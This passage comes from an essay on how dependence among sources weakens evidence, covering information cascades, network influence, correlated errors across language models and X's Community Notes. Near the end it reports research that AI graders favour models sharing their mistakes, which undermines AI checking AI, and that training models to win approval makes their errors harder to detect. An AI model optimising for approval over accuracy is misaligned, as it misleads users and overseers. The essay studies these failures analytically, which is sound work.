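| Copies X 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Examines X's reasons and looks for objections | 90% | 45% | 89% |
| Works separately and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Goldman calls someone like Y in the first two rows a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. The third row shows that Y can learn of a claim from X and still add support for it, as long as Y would have rejected some of X's mistakes.

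A minority can deserve more trust than a majority if its members reached their views independently and the majority did not. If every original judgement is 80% reliable, two experts who worked separately are 80% likely to be right against ten who all copied a single colleague. Goldman says creationists would not become more believable than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replies that experts in the same field have very often learned from the same people, even if they have never influenced each other. They may also stand to gain from the same answer. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may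 have funded research on more promising drugs, but agreement among several company-funded studies is still weaker evidence that a drug is good.

### What followers can add

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that followers add no support to a view, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more people hold. His main point, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. For example, people who rely on a local weather forecaster may be very bad at predicting the weather themselves but know that her past forecasts were right.

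Suppose a listener hears a forecaster predict a cold day, and thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be skilled (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right half the time). If the listener had no opinion about the weather beforehand, he should now be 70% sure it will be cold. He then learns that a neighbour who knows the forecaster's record relies on her forecasts. If the neighbour would rely on 80% of skilled forecasters and 20% of guessers, the listener should now be 80% sure that the forecaster is skilled and 82% sure that it will be cold.

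Coady is therefore right that a follower can add support. But more followers of this kind could not raise the listener's confidence above 90%, because even a skilled forecaster is wrong one time in ten. A second skilled forecaster with independent errors could raise it to 99%. The example also passes Goldman's own test, since the neighbour is more likely to agree with forecasts that turn out to be right.

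Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would know whose work deserved trust, so laypeople would still have reason to side with the majority. This is true, but the majority's support would then be no stronger as evidence than the work of those few.

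Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's defence of rumours. Coady argues that people tend to repeat the rumours they find plausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra accepts that this happens in many workplaces, where people care about the truth, some of them have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. But a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as when anti-Semites in medieval Europe spread false stories that Jews committed ritual murder.

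Lackey also thinks that followers can add support, provided they assess their source and watch for signs of error. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies that this depends on whether the listener could have predicted the agreement. If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after considering whether she is good at logic, an onlooker can learn from his agreement that he thinks she is. If the onlooker already knew that, and knew he would copy whatever she wrote, his answer adds no support.

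People who use the same method can also be predictable without copying each other. In one of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker should be 50% sure that it is male, because the millions all used the same method and their answers count as one opinion. If Dawn had agreed with them, and the two methods' errors were independent, he should have been 99% sure that they were right.

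Barnett's millions of chicken experts each look at the chicken and reach their own conclusion, yet they all make the same mistakes. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) distinguishes between experts who decide autonomously and experts who have different perspectives, and argues that groups benefit from both. Barnett's experts decide autonomously but do not have different perspectives.

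### How sensible people can follow one another into error

Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people sensibly follow others regardless of their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper. He may reject it even if he rather likes it. If he does, the next referee will hear of three rejections, though the third adds no evidence about the paper.

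Their basic model resembles the guessing game that Weizsäcker studied, in which players see earlier choices but not the private clues behind them. Here people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new drug, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose each clue is right two times in three and the drug is good.

The first person follows her clue. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. There are three possible outcomes:

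- both adopt the drug, with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9;
- both reject it, with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9;
- they split, with probability 2/9.

If the first two people both adopt the drug, the third person works out that this had a 5/9 chance of happening if the drug is good and a 2/9 chance if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 5 to 2. A clue that it is bad would only halve those odds, to 5 to 4, so she adopts the drug whatever her clue is. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, which leaves the fourth person in the same position, and everyone from then on adopts the drug too. In the same way, two initial rejections lead everyone to reject it. If the first two people make different choices, those choices cancel out and the next two start as the first two did.

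A cascade almost always starts within ten people. The chance that it settles on the wrong answer is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 29%, however many people join. Someone who relied only on her own clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of a million does only slightly better than one person. If the first 101 people had shared their clues and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. More accurate clues also help, but even if each clue is right 90% of the time, 6% of cascades settle on the wrong answer.

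Real crowds may do somewhat better than this. The players in Weizsäcker's data followed others too little, and when players do that, later players can learn more from earlier choices.

### Why a small disclosure can overturn a cascade

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. Suppose a drug is bad but everyone is adopting it. Before considering her own clue, the millionth person should still put the odds that it is good at only 5 to 2, or 71%. A regulator then publishes an unfavourable result from a test that is right two times in three, which lowers the odds to 5 to 4. The next person with an unfavourable clue will reject the drug, so people's choices start to reveal their clues again. From that point, people have a 57% chance of settling on the right answer.

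If the test were right 90% of the time, the odds would fall to 5 to 18. Even someone with a favourable clue should then reject the drug, so everyone would switch at once. A single test could not make everyone switch if a million people had judged the drug independently and most had found it good.

Distrust would make the error much harder to correct. In an echo chamber, a leader might have convinced people that the regulator had only a 10% chance of being reliable and was otherwise guessing. The more accurate test would then change the odds by a factor of 1.17. Nobody would behave differently, because the odds must change by a factor of more than 1.25 before anyone in the cascade will act on a contrary clue. People in an ordinary cascade have no such reason to dismiss the test.

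But a cascade is easy to correct only if people realise how little evidence started it. Someone who sees ten adopters and treats each as a separate clue will put the odds that the drug is good at about 1,000 to 1. She will still be 99% sure of it after the more accurate test suggests otherwise.

### When one source keeps its influence

People in a cascade see only one another's choices. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who share their estimates. Everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of estimates from the people they listen to. When the group reaches agreement, its answer is a weighted average of everyone's first estimates, and each person's weight in that average is called their influence.

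Golub and Jackson prove that the answer approaches the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the largest influence shrinks towards zero. Independent errors cancel out when each counts for very little, but an error that always counts for 30% stays in the answer. If all the first estimates are equally accurate, the answer is as good as a simple average of

1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + ... + *w*ₙ²)

independent estimates, where the *w*s are the influences. If one source keeps 30% of the influence, this number can't exceed 11, even in a population of a million.

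A population that consults a few AI systems is likely to fail this condition. If three systems each have 30% of the influence, the population's answer is worth fewer than four independent estimates. People who never use a chatbot still add to these systems' influence if their doctors, teachers and newspapers use them. The lock-in hypothesis adds the problem that the systems may be learning from the same population.

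Even when the condition fails, a very accurate AI system could bring people closer to the truth than they would get without it, particularly where human errors aren't independent either, as with the rope around the equator. But adding more people would not remove the system's remaining errors.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Consulting several AI systems protects people only if the systems make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from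 different companies and had different designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When one model graded others, it favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. This is a problem for developers who use AI systems to check other AI systems, because the checker is most likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

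Part of the similarity in models' mistakes may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. The questions that capable models still get wrong may also be misleading enough to fool anyone. But if a user asks such a question, two models that make the same mistake will both mislead her.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra sources. If *n* sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

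*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as about 1.5 independent sources. However many similar models someone adds, the number never rises above 1.7. A doctor whose errors were independent of the models' would add 0.5 even if her average squared error were twice as large as one model's, which is more than any number of further models could add. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration. The 60% that Kim and colleagues report measures something else, namely how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

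The next table applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. A patient asks a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, then a second source that is equally accurate and gives the same answer.

| Second source | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| The same model again, which always repeats its answer | 90% |
| Another model whose errors correlate with the first at 0.6 | 93% |
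| A source with independent errors | 99% |

If the patient treats another chatbot's agreement as independent evidence, she will think her chance of being wrong is 1% when it is 7%.

### Stating where an opinion came from

Cascades start because people can see what others concluded but not why. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an online essay, suggests that people make their reasons visible by saying when they are deferring, naming the source, and separating what they observed themselves from what they heard. Someone comparing two Covid-19 vaccines might report what a chatbot told her, then add that she has had both and noticed fewer side effects from one. The essay also suggests that anyone who has changed a probability estimate because of other people's opinions should give the earlier estimate too.

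The essay offers no evidence that these habits work, but the cascade model shows why they should. If the third person says, "My clue was bad, but I'm adopting the drug because the first two did", she still makes the best choice for herself, and the fourth person learns her clue. Naming sources also prevents double counting. Two friends might recommend a drug, each relying on a doctor who is right 80% of the time. A listener who had no opinion should be 94% sure if the friends saw different doctors with independent errors, but only 80% sure if they saw the same one. When people name their sources, someone who knows that a study is flawed can also warn everyone who relied on it.

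People may misremember what they thought before they heard the answer, so their earlier estimate is more trustworthy if they recorded it before consulting others. Deciding first also reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. But a private record helps only the person who made it, so to prevent a cascade, she has to show it to the people who decide after her.

These habits are least useful for claims that hardly anyone can check. Someone with no evidence about a drug has no independent view to record, and if she writes down a guess picked up from the news, others may mistake it for an independent view. People also have reasons not to admit that they are deferring. The essay notes that they often leave out their sources to sound clever, and that a norm of defending one's claims in debate pressures them to pretend they worked things out for themselves. It suggests that people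 should be able to tell a critic, without embarrassment, to argue with the person they are deferring to.

A chatbot can't easily follow this advice. It can name the web pages it has just searched, but much of what it writes comes from training data in which thousands of people may have repeated one another. Users therefore can't tell how many independent observations support an answer, and the chatbot may be unable to determine this either.

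### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with dependence in a different way. Users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. Its basic formula predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

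where *μ* is an overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and X publishes notes that score highly on it. A thousand ratings from one side therefore can't get a note published if a shared viewpoint explains them.

This makes sense by Goldman's test. Suppose a note embarrasses a conservative politician. Liberal raters might approve it 90% of the time if it is accurate and 80% if it isn't, while conservative raters approve it 40% of the time if it is accurate and 10% if it isn't. One conservative's approval then multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by four. About a dozen liberals would have to approve it to have the same effect, even if they judged separately.

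*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that publishing a note on a false post cut later reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only slightly more than a tenth, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Many posts also go uncorrected because a note must win enough support from both sides to appear. *Supernotes* (De et al., 2024) reports that no note met this requirement on 91% of the posts for which someone proposed one.

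De and colleagues tried to close this gap with AI. They used a language model to combine the notes people had proposed for a post into many new versions, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, to pick the version most likely to win support from people with different views. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the AI-written note to the best existing one 75% of the time. X began allowing AI systems to propose notes in 2025, but people still decided which ones to publish.

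Raters' preferences are weaker evidence of accuracy when AI systems write the notes. The system in this experiment chose notes by predicting approval, and Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder to notice. Requiring approval from both sides helps screen out notes that favor one side, but not fluent errors that neither side can detect. Researchers could measure this risk by having specialists check a sample of published notes without telling them which ones an AI system wrote.

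The method also depends on opponents having different sources. Conservatives and liberals may share a mistaken intuition about a scientific question that has never divided them. If conservative and liberal raters on X ask the same chatbot whether a note is accurate, their agreement may reflect only the chatbot's answer.
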